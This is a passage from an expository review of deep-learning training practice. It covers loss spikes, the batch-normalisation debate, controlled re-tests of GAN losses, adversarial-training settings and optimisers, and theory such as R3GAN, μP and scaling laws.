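| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

Every half hour, a program checked the largest model's loss and restarted training if it found ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and a peak above 1.2. These thresholds suited only that run, and engineers would have had to reset them if the usual loss had changed.

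Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared later. The program resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The engineers deliberately set no limit on how many times the program could resume from the same checkpoint, so that a person could tell from repeated failures which checkpoint to abandon.

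The evidence suggests that particular batches are only part of the cause of spikes, which weakens the case for skipping data. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters received the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one, whose learning rate was twice as high, had four times as many spikes in its final run. Chen and colleagues found that skipping data in small models only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

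Adam itself may cause some spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces them to the running average of squared gradients. While gradients are small, this average shrinks, so Adam divides by a smaller number and takes longer steps for the same gradient. With the common setting of 0.999, the average can fall to 37% of its value in 1,000 steps, after which a step is 1.65 times as long for the same gradient. Eventually training crosses the stability threshold and the loss jumps. In a small transformer, all seven spikes came when the curvature, measured along the gradient and corrected for Adam, stayed above the threshold of 2/η. Averaging over fewer steps made spikes rarer in a 187-million-parameter model. But K2-Horizon still had hundreds of spikes with a setting of 0.95, which averages over roughly 20 steps instead of 1,000.

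Whether a spike requires action also varies. During training of *BioMatrix* (2026), a model of proteins, molecules and text, the loss recovered from every spike within a few steps, and tests on held-out data showed no lasting harm. The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) did not recover by themselves. Their developers could not trace the spikes to particular data, but prevented them by moving the normalisation layers and having Adam average gradient statistics over fewer steps.

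### Why batch normalisation works

Batch normalisation is probably the best-documented case of a trick that outlived its explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to solve a problem they called internal covariate shift. Each layer's input is the output of the layers before it, so whenever those layers change, the distribution of the input changes too. They argued that a layer would learn faster if it did not constantly have to adapt. Their method standardises each unit's values across the batch, then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

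output = γ × (value − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

The results were impressive. An image classifier reached the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps, and it tolerated much higher learning rates.

Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise after each normalisation layer in an image classifier, changing the noise's mean and spread at every step. This made the inputs of later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. If batch normalisation worked by keeping these inputs stable, the noisy network should have trained badly. But it trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and better than the network without batch normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

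They also measured the shift by comparing a layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers had updated. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, it should have made the two gradients more alike, but it often made them less alike. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the two gradients were almost the same without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it, even though the normalised network trained much better.

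Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. This would explain the higher learning rates, since the classical guarantee also allows longer steps on a smoother loss. With batch normalisation, they measured far less change in the gradient along the direction of a step, and they proved a bound for adding one such layer to a network. The bound contains the factor γ²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs across the batch. It guarantees a gentler slope if σ is at least as large as γ, which they say is common in practice. But the theorem compares two networks at a single moment and treats γ and β as fixed, so it does not prove that training is faster.

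Other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well as batch normalisation, even when they made the distributions less stable than they were without normalisation. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that its success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

Recent books explain batch normalisation differently, but an engineer can use the method equally well with either explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, still gives the older one, introducing the method as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) favours the smoothing explanation, partly because it is easier to test, but treats the two as complementary.

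### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper with Ben Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become "alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He complained that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked but hardly anyone understood.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this with cryptography before Claude Shannon developed a mathematical theory of it. The comparison fits adversarial defences well, because early codemakers could test a cipher only against the attacks they knew. Many of the defences that Croce and Hein broke had looked strong because they too had been tested only against attacks their designers knew.

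Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He also considered the demand for theory dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, because the networks had no guarantee of convergence, even though they worked well in many situations. He compared choosing a method only because one can prove things about it to searching for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

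LeCun's best point is the one about neural networks, because it describes a real drawback of insisting on proof. An engineer who used only convex methods for their guarantees would have missed most of the progress since then. His list of inventions is weaker evidence because it contains only successes, and alchemists also had working recipes despite being wrong about why they worked.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. He said the problem was a lack of teaching rather than a lack of theory. Experts like LeCun had built their intuition through many experiments, and newcomers had no easy way to acquire it. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would explain the parts of a network one at a time.

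The noise test of batch normalisation was an experiment of this kind, and Santurkar and colleagues thanked both Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. As LeCun would have recommended, engineers had not waited for a correct explanation, and they had gained three years of faster training. But for those three years they repeated a doubtful explanation that anyone with a standard image classifier could have tested. The ganhacks list falls short of what Rahimi was asking for because it gives instructions and some references but no measurements of what each trick does by itself.

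## How strong is the experimental evidence for these tricks?

The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from people testing their own methods. They often spend a long time finding settings that suit the new method, then compare it with an older one whose settings come from an earlier paper. In a controlled re-test, every method gets the same network, data and tuning budget (the number of settings a researcher may try). Careful researchers also repeat each run with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and usually the order of the examples.

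Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose both have the same average score, and individual runs vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If an author tries 20 versions of one method and reports the best, that score will be about 3.7 points above the average, and a single run of the other method will usually score lower.

### GAN losses with equal budgets

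In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GANs with different losses on four image datasets. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random settings, then retrained the best one with 50 seeds. Repeating the whole study would take one graphics processor almost seven years. The table gives the average FID (lower is better) for six of the GANs, with the standard deviation between seeds. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes.

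| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original min-max loss | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
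| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any newer loss consistently beat the non-saturating one. WGAN-GP, for example, had the best score of all seven GANs on CelebA and the worst on MNIST. The Wasserstein GAN came closest, with a better average score than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST was tiny. But it was more sensitive to its settings. When the researchers chose a narrow range of settings on Fashion-MNIST and reused it on the other datasets, the non-saturating GAN performed better.

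The Wasserstein GAN and WGAN-GP had the two best averages on CIFAR-10 here, which one would not have predicted from convergence theory. In Mescheder and colleagues' analysis, they were the only methods that could fail to converge even on spread-out data.

The choice of seed also affects the results. Training the non-saturating GAN ten times on CIFAR-10 and reporting only the best run would give an expected FID of about 55.6, almost the same as the Wasserstein GAN's average. This kind of reporting also hides failures. For some losses and datasets, up to a fifth of the runs failed or ended in severe mode collapse. Lucic and colleagues left such outliers out of the averages but marked where they occurred.

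In a follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) used deeper networks and tested ways of restraining the discriminator. They trained 24 settings from earlier papers with five seeds each, and used an automatic search to find up to 240 more. This time one method, spectral normalisation, stood out. It improved the images on both of the larger datasets, with three losses and two architectures. WGAN-GP's gradient penalty sometimes helped but needed more tuning. In one comparison, the penalty reached an FID below 100 only after at least six settings were tried, while spectral normalisation did better with two. Batch normalisation in the discriminator made the results worse.

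Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation when the computing budget is small, which matches Beckham's experience. They left R1, the penalty with a proof of local convergence, to future work.

They also found that published scores are hard to compare. Researchers calculate FID from different numbers of images, and some use the training set while others use the test set, which can change the result by more than 10%. By comparison, the non-saturating GAN is only 6% behind the best CIFAR-10 score in the table above. Papers also left out details of the architecture or image cropping, and the code sometimes differed from the published description.

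### An overlooked setting in adversarial training

Rice and colleagues showed that plain adversarial training could match TRADES if it stopped early. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that early stopping could not fully explain this result, because the released TRADES code also stops early. Rice and colleagues' networks were more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original ones even without early stopping.

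They therefore compared the settings in 21 papers that had trained networks on CIFAR-10. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and the length of training from 30 to 300 passes through the data. The papers also used three different strengths of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Pang and colleagues trained the same network with each strength and otherwise identical settings:

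| Weight decay | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy rises by more than 7 points against PGD and almost 6 against AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes, so an engineer who tracked only that would miss the problem. The settings in the TRADES code differ from those of Rice and colleagues in weight decay and two smaller details, and these differences produced a gap of about 5 points.

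A difference in weight decay can hide a real improvement or create a false one. With the same network and a weight decay of 0.0002 for both methods, TRADES beats plain adversarial training by 2.2 points under AutoAttack. With 0.0005 for both, it leads by 1.6. But if only plain adversarial training gets the better value, 0.0005, TRADES falls 1.3 points behind, and if only TRADES gets it, TRADES leads by 5.1. The equal comparisons suggest that TRADES modestly improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 2 points in this network.

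Most of the other tricks that Pang and colleagues tested had small effects. Learning-rate warm-up made almost no difference. Mild label smoothing, which replaces "100% cat" with something like "90% cat", added half a point to a point of robust accuracy. But Adam, the optimizer recommended in the ganhacks list, was more than 4 points worse under AutoAttack than gradient descent with momentum. Pang and colleagues give only one initial learning rate for Adam, so this comparison may be unfair.

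One trick looked good only because it was tested against a weak attack. During training, ending the search for adversarial examples early raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 4 points and barely changed robust accuracy against PGD. Against AutoAttack, a stronger attack, robust accuracy fell by about 2 points.

These results come from CIFAR-10 alone, and the size of the effect depends on the training method. For two faster forms of adversarial training, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.1 to 1.4 points.

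### Conflicting advice in reinforcement learning

By 2025, people who trained language models on problems with checkable answers were giving each other contradictory advice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the competing techniques in a single software framework. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version (trained only to predict text) and an aligned version (trained further to follow instructions and reason). They trained the models on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each, and tested them on six collections of mathematics problems.

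One dispute concerned how to turn rewards into updates. A common method is to subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, so that above-average answers become more likely. Suppose a batch has 1,024 answers, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If half are correct, correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get −1 after this calculation. If only ten are wrong, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.1 and each wrong answer gets about −10. A few failures on easy problems can therefore cause very large updates. When Liu and colleagues left out the division, training became more stable on easy problems, but the change made little difference on hard ones.

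A second technique, "Clip-Higher", changes a limit on each update. The standard algorithm, PPO, stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, for example from 1% to about 1.2%. Clip-Higher raises this limit, typically to 28%, so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. It helped the aligned models, but had little effect on the base models and sometimes made them worse. The best limit also varied with model size, from 32% for the 4-billion-parameter model, the highest value tested, to 28% for the larger one.

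Researchers also disagreed about how to treat long answers. If every answer has equal weight, each token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as each token in a 1,000-token answer. Weighting every token equally worked better for base models, but weighting every answer equally usually worked better for aligned models. Ignoring answers that exceeded the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less when it was 20,000.

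Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques that had worked well on base models into a recipe called Lite PPO. It weights all tokens equally, and it normalizes rewards by subtracting the average for each problem and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On base models, it beat GRPO, a widely used algorithm, and DAPO, which combines five techniques. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving.

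The result shows that using more tricks can work worse than using fewer, but not that Lite PPO is the best choice in general. Liu and colleagues chose its components using the same models and tests on which they later compared it with other methods, which gave it an advantage. Their published configuration lists only one random seed, and they warn that other model families may behave differently.

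### How much faster are the new optimisers?

Most large language models have been trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Many papers have proposed replacements, usually with the claim that these reach the same loss with less data. A speed-up of 2 means that AdamW needs twice as many tokens as the replacement to reach the same loss.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 to 2 times for most of these methods and 3 times for one. They found that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Several teams had copied its settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore seem twice as fast if its inventors tuned its learning rate but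 not AdamW's.

Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They repeated this at several model sizes and with different amounts of data, then used the pattern to predict good settings for their largest models. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based methods, which treat a layer's weights as a table rather than adjusting each weight separately. Muon, for example, gives an update about the same strength in every direction. If an update would stretch one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, Muon makes both about 1.

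Even this advantage shrank in larger models. Muon and another matrix-based method, SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten standard tests, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a modest amount of data.

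One of the claims of a twofold speed-up, for an optimiser called Sophia, seems to have come from a failure to fully shuffle the training data. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but the incomplete shuffling made AdamW work best at a much lower learning rate than it would with shuffled data. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 0.5 billion parameters.

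Careful studies can still disagree. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models and found that AdEMAMix and MARS did best at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues had not included AdEMAMix, and in their tests Muon clearly beat MARS. They attribute the difference mainly to batch size, because MARS and AdEMAMix average out the noise that small batches cause. At 720 million parameters, where the two studies' batch sizes were closer, they attribute it to learning rates instead. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the optimisers from both studies under each study's conditions.

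Semenov and colleagues also re-tested some common training practices. Adding z-loss had little effect, although their models were much smaller than those in which logit growth causes trouble. For AdamW, averaging squared gradients over about 1,000 steps gave a lower loss than the popular choice of about 20. But the shorter average can make loss spikes rarer, so the setting with the lowest final loss may not be the most stable.

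### From small models to large ones

NVIDIA's experiments were much larger than those in these two studies. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens, and Muon and SOAP beat AdamW throughout. The advantage was greatest with very large batches, where AdamW became unstable. The largest model reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even though the Muon batches were twice as large. The Muon version averaged 63.5% on programming tests, compared with 59.0% for the AdamW version, but it did worse on mathematics, averaging 80.8% to AdamW's 84.0%.

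This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' forecast for models with 7 billion parameters, but the conditions were very different. NVIDIA's batches contained at least 25 million tokens, around 50 times as many as a typical batch in the earlier study, and its largest models used only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Khona and colleagues also tuned the optimisers less thoroughly, using a rule that makes all of them change the weights by similar amounts instead of searching for the best learning rate for each. Wen and colleagues had found that even similar optimisers can need quite different settings, so the rule could have favoured either side.

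A small test would also have missed a failure of SOAP that appeared in larger models. The standard version of SOAP updates some of its internal tables only every ten steps, using slightly outdated gradients. This caused swings in the loss that eventually died down in a model with 621 million parameters, but it made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the tables at every step and including the current gradient.

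A method can also need less data but more time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser and trained the chosen versions with the same five seeds. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But its calculations took more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW. With equal time, Muon still did better on images, but on language AdamW's loss averaged over training was 3% to 7% lower.

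The timings apply only to models with at most 34 million parameters and to a basic version of Muon's code. In large models with better code, the extra time can be below 10%. Muon was also harder to tune. A random choice among the 23 settings gave a result on average 13.7% worse than Muon's best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. After ten tries, the gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%.

### When an experiment can replace a theorem

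These re-tests overturned many claims, but they also show how experiments can produce dependable results. A training run is unusually easy to repeat, and a researcher can start from the same weights, change one setting and record every number inside the network. If Muon and AdamW were equally good, Muon would win all 20 of Akhtar and colleagues' comparisons only about one time in a million. That calculation accounts only for luck with the random seed. The comparisons cover just four tasks, so they are much weaker evidence about which optimizer would do better on a fifth.

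Confidence in a finding should grow when different teams reach it under different conditions. With equal data, Muon beat AdamW in Akhtar and colleagues' tiny models, in Wen and colleagues' medium-sized ones and in NVIDIA's largest. Semenov and colleagues found that basic Muon did worse than AdamW with small batches, but a version with weight decay on all parameters did much better. An engineer can reasonably expect Muon to save some data at ordinary batch sizes, but there is no similar agreement that it halves the amount needed.

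Detailed measurement can also reveal regularities that nobody can yet explain. Cohen and colleagues found the edge of stability this way, and the pattern was reliable enough to use during the two years before theorists could explain it.

Public benchmarks make it harder for inventors to choose a test that favours their method. AutoAttack does this for adversarial defences, and AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, does it for optimisers by fixing the hardware, tasks and tuning rules. As another safeguard, Akhtar and colleagues made all their choices before they looked at the test data. A benchmark used for years can still mislead, because researchers gradually adapt their methods to it.

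Repeating training runs is affordable only for small models. Semenov and colleagues' 2,900 models took about 30,000 hours on graphics processors, which is within a university's budget. A single run on a trillion tokens costs far more, so few laboratories could repeat one with five seeds and 23 settings. For the largest models, engineers mostly have to rely on small experiments and hope that the results hold at larger scale.

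## Where has theory replaced trial and error?

Theory has replaced trial and error in only a few places, and engineers still run experiments there. For GANs, researchers have built a loss with a proof of local convergence and dropped many of the older tricks. For language models, theorists have worked out how the learning rate should change as a network grows, so engineers can tune it on a small network instead of a large one.

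### A GAN without the old tricks

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, argued that the usual tricks become unnecessary once the loss behaves well. Their design, R3GAN, uses two gradient penalties, R1 and R2, which keep the discriminator's output nearly flat around real and generated images. It also replaces the original loss with one that compares images in pairs:

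average of f(D(G(z)) − D(x)), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The discriminator D raises this value by giving the generated image G(z) a higher score than the real image x. The generator lowers it by closing or reversing that gap.

The pairing is meant to prevent mode collapse. Under the original loss, one boundary may be enough to separate all the real images from all the generated ones. The generator can then succeed by moving its images just across that boundary, even if they all end up alike. The paired loss depends only on how a generated image's score compares with a real image's score. Sun and colleagues had already proved that this removes the local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data.

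Training can still fail to converge, as it does in the Dirac-GAN. The discriminator always scores the only real data point zero, so the paired loss is f(θψ). This differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the updates are the same, and simultaneous steps still move θ and ψ away from the solution. Huang and colleagues proved that adding either the R1 or R2 gradient penalty gives local convergence, under assumptions like those of Mescheder and colleagues.

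### Why local convergence was not enough

Huang and colleagues tested the loss on Stacked MNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible combinations are equally common, and a separate classifier can count how many a generator produces.

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Paired | R1 only | Training diverged |
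| Original | R1 only | Training diverged |

Both failed methods have a proof of local convergence. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Each time, the discriminator became extremely steep at the generated images. R1 limits the steepness only at real images. This is enough near the solution, where the generated images are in the same places as the real ones. At the start of training, the generated images are far from the real ones, and a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real images and very steep elsewhere.

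The theorem is still correct, because a random start may not be close enough to the solution. R1 alone was enough for Mescheder and colleagues' ImageNet GAN and for a simplified face generator that Huang and colleagues trained. Nobody has proved that using both penalties makes training converge from a random start, so the case for using both rests on experiments and a plausible explanation.

Stability also did not guarantee variety. With both penalties, the original loss trained without diverging but missed 307 of the 1,000 combinations.

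### How much the new loss contributed

Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator, in stages. They removed ten of its features, added the new loss, and updated the architecture. In every version, each network had about 25 million parameters, and training used the same number of face images, each 256 pixels wide.

| Version | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
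| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| The same, with the new loss | 11.65 |
| First update of the architecture | 9.95 |
| Second update of the architecture | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered the FID by 0.8 and the new architecture lowered it by another 4.6, so the architecture accounted for about 85% of the recovery. Huang and colleagues found that architecture by experiment, starting from designs that had worked in image classifiers. For example, they rejected smooth activation functions because these made the FID worse, even though many convergence proofs assume smoothness.

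They argue that the stable loss allowed them to modernise the architecture. This may be true, but the comparison does not test it, because none of the five versions combines the new architecture with the old loss.

R3GAN also relies on tricks. After removing one StyleGAN2 feature, Huang and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a fiftieth of its former value. They also turned off momentum and started some layers at zero to stop the network's values from growing. For their final models, they tuned the hyperparameters and trained for longer, which lowered the FID on faces to 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN had a slightly worse FID than StyleGAN-XL (1.96 against 1.85) but better recall (0.57 against 0.47), which suggests that its images were more varied. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on large ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text.

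### The guarantee in an applied paper

Other researchers can leave out these qualifications when they adopt a method. *Beyond Data Scarcity* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used R3GAN to generate images of human embryos because its classifier had too few examples of the brief three-cell stage. The paper says that R3GAN's "theoretically grounded" loss removes the need for heuristics such as weight-initialisation tricks. But R3GAN uses a special initialisation, and the paper doesn't mention that the convergence proof is only local.

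Pan and colleagues still had to do a lot of tuning in their own experiments. In R3GAN's standard settings for faces, the strength of the gradient penalties falls from 150 to 15 early in training. With a version of these settings adapted to about 3,600 embryo images, the FID was about 259. Changing the settings much more gradually during training lowered it to 70. Pan and colleagues then reversed the schedule, raising the penalty strength from 15 to 150, and the FID fell to 60. Lowering the range to 5–40, training for longer and using more image augmentation brought it to 36.

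They could not have chosen the schedule from the theorem, because local convergence holds for any positive penalty strength if the learning rate is small enough. Their theoretical argument for reversing the schedule was that the penalty should matter most near the solution, which the generator approaches late in training. But the same argument would also apply to the face dataset, where R3GAN's designers had used the opposite schedule.

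The generated images were still useful. After Pan and colleagues added 2,000 of them to the training set, the classifier recognised 69% of real three-cell embryos, up from 6%, but the share of its three-cell labels that were correct fell from 80% to 52%.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger network

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is probably the clearest case of theory replacing trial and error. It is a set of rules for changing the learning rate and the starting weights as a network gets wider. With these rules, an engineer can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it to calculate the rate for a large one.

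A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. At each step, Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the inputs have typical size 1 and all the weight changes push the total in the same direction, one step changes the total by about nη. With 256 inputs and η = 0.004, the change is about 1. With 4,096 inputs and the same learning rate, it is about 16, which could easily make training unstable. Dividing η by 16, to 0.00025, brings the change back to about 1.

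Simon and colleagues write such rules in the form

η = η₀ × width^c

Theory gives the exponent c, which is −1 in this example, and the engineer finds η₀ by experiment. Running these experiments on a small network can save a lot of computation. A layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 has 256 times as many weights as one that connects 256 to 256, so fifty trial runs on the small network take about a fifth as much computation as one equally long run on the large network.

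The exponents come from an analysis of infinitely wide networks. Most choices of exponents make training diverge or have no effect. Of the rest, one group leads to the lazy regime, in which the hidden layers hardly change, and μP is the choice that lets them keep learning features. Real networks have a finite width, so the method works only if the best η₀ approaches a fixed value quickly as width increases. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this happens at the widths engineers use.

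One known failure involves weight decay. The usual AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, so when μP lowers η, it also weakens the decay. In the example, with λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink a weight to 1.8% of its starting value over 10,000 steps in the small network, but only to 78% in the large one.

The remedy is independent weight decay, which removes the same fraction of each weight whatever the learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that language models needed it for learning rates to transfer well with μP, and argues that weight decay is a central reason why transfer works at all. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), however, reports that learning rates transferred reliably in some networks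 that used neither μP nor weight decay, and that weight decay could not fix the unstable networks. Transfer also became less reliable when the training data grew along with the model, as it usually does in practice.

By treating training as a continuous motion with random noise, theorists have derived rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. With stochastic gradient descent, an engineer who makes the batch four times as large can also make the learning rate four times as large and take a quarter as many steps, and the weights will follow nearly the same path. With Adam, the learning rate should only double, because it scales with the square root of the batch size. Engineers can use these rules to keep the same behaviour at a new batch size, but not to decide which batch size to use.

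Mu and Klabjan also used their convergence theorem to derive a rule that sets the learning rate based on the size of the current weights. On CIFAR-10, training was faster and more stable with this rule than with constant learning rates.

### Scaling laws

Engineers also use small networks to predict how well a large one will do. Within one family of architectures, the test loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the dataset or the amount of computation grows. This regularity is a scaling law, and for model size its simplest form is

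loss = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to measurements. Suppose that a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 4.0 and one with 100 million has a loss of 3.18. Then b is about 0.1, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.52 at 1 billion parameters and 2.0 at 10 billion. Halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

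These predictions help companies decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. But the law summarizes past measurements, and no theorem establishes how far it extends. Nobody knows why the curve has this shape. Proposed explanations include the number of ways the data vary and the way a task divides into common and rare parts. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent b from the data and the architecture. An engineer who changes either therefore has to fit a new curve. The law also describes average loss, which is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task.

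Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with early laws of physics such as Kepler's, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them. The comparison is reasonable, but many measured patterns never led to a deeper law.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", that would explain such patterns. They want it to resemble physics more than classical learning theory, making accurate predictions about typical training runs instead of proving bounds on the worst possible one. One of their examples is the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a real gas well without tracking individual molecules.

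Predicting typical runs avoids the problem that makes many worst-case bounds vacuous, but such a prediction can fail on a particular run without warning.

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Some overall measurements, such as test loss and sharpness, follow simple laws.
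- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as in μP and central flows.
- Networks with different designs or training data often behave alike.

The toy network w₂·w₁·x is a case that theorists can solve. Suppose the correct product is s, both weights start equal, and training takes infinitely small steps. With a suitable unit of time, the product p follows

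dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

p grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. If p starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 0.46 when s is 10 and at time 3.45 when s is 1. For suitable data and starting weights, the training of a deep network without activation functions splits into many separate equations of this type, so the network learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler patterns first, but no exact solution covers them.

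An experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeat, shows that analyzing very wide networks can help explain how smaller ones train. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, the network learned features, as its weights moved a long way and lined up with the directions the three-unit network used. When only the multiplier was changed, to 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, which is called the lazy regime.

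Diffusion models with quite different architectures can produce almost identical images when they start from the same noise. If such similar behaviour across designs is common, a theory that explains one design may apply to others. The evidence that networks also develop similar internal features is less secure, because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Other theorists still want general bounds. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) proves that training reaches the lowest possible training loss if it makes the gradient small while controlling the eigenvalues of a "structure matrix". A small gradient alone is not enough, as the toy network shows at (0, 0). An engineer would still need to know in advance that a deep network will meet both conditions.

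### The case against a theory

Simon and colleagues answer five objections to their programme, including that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large networks are recent, that far more researchers now study them, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they are not evidence that a theory exists.

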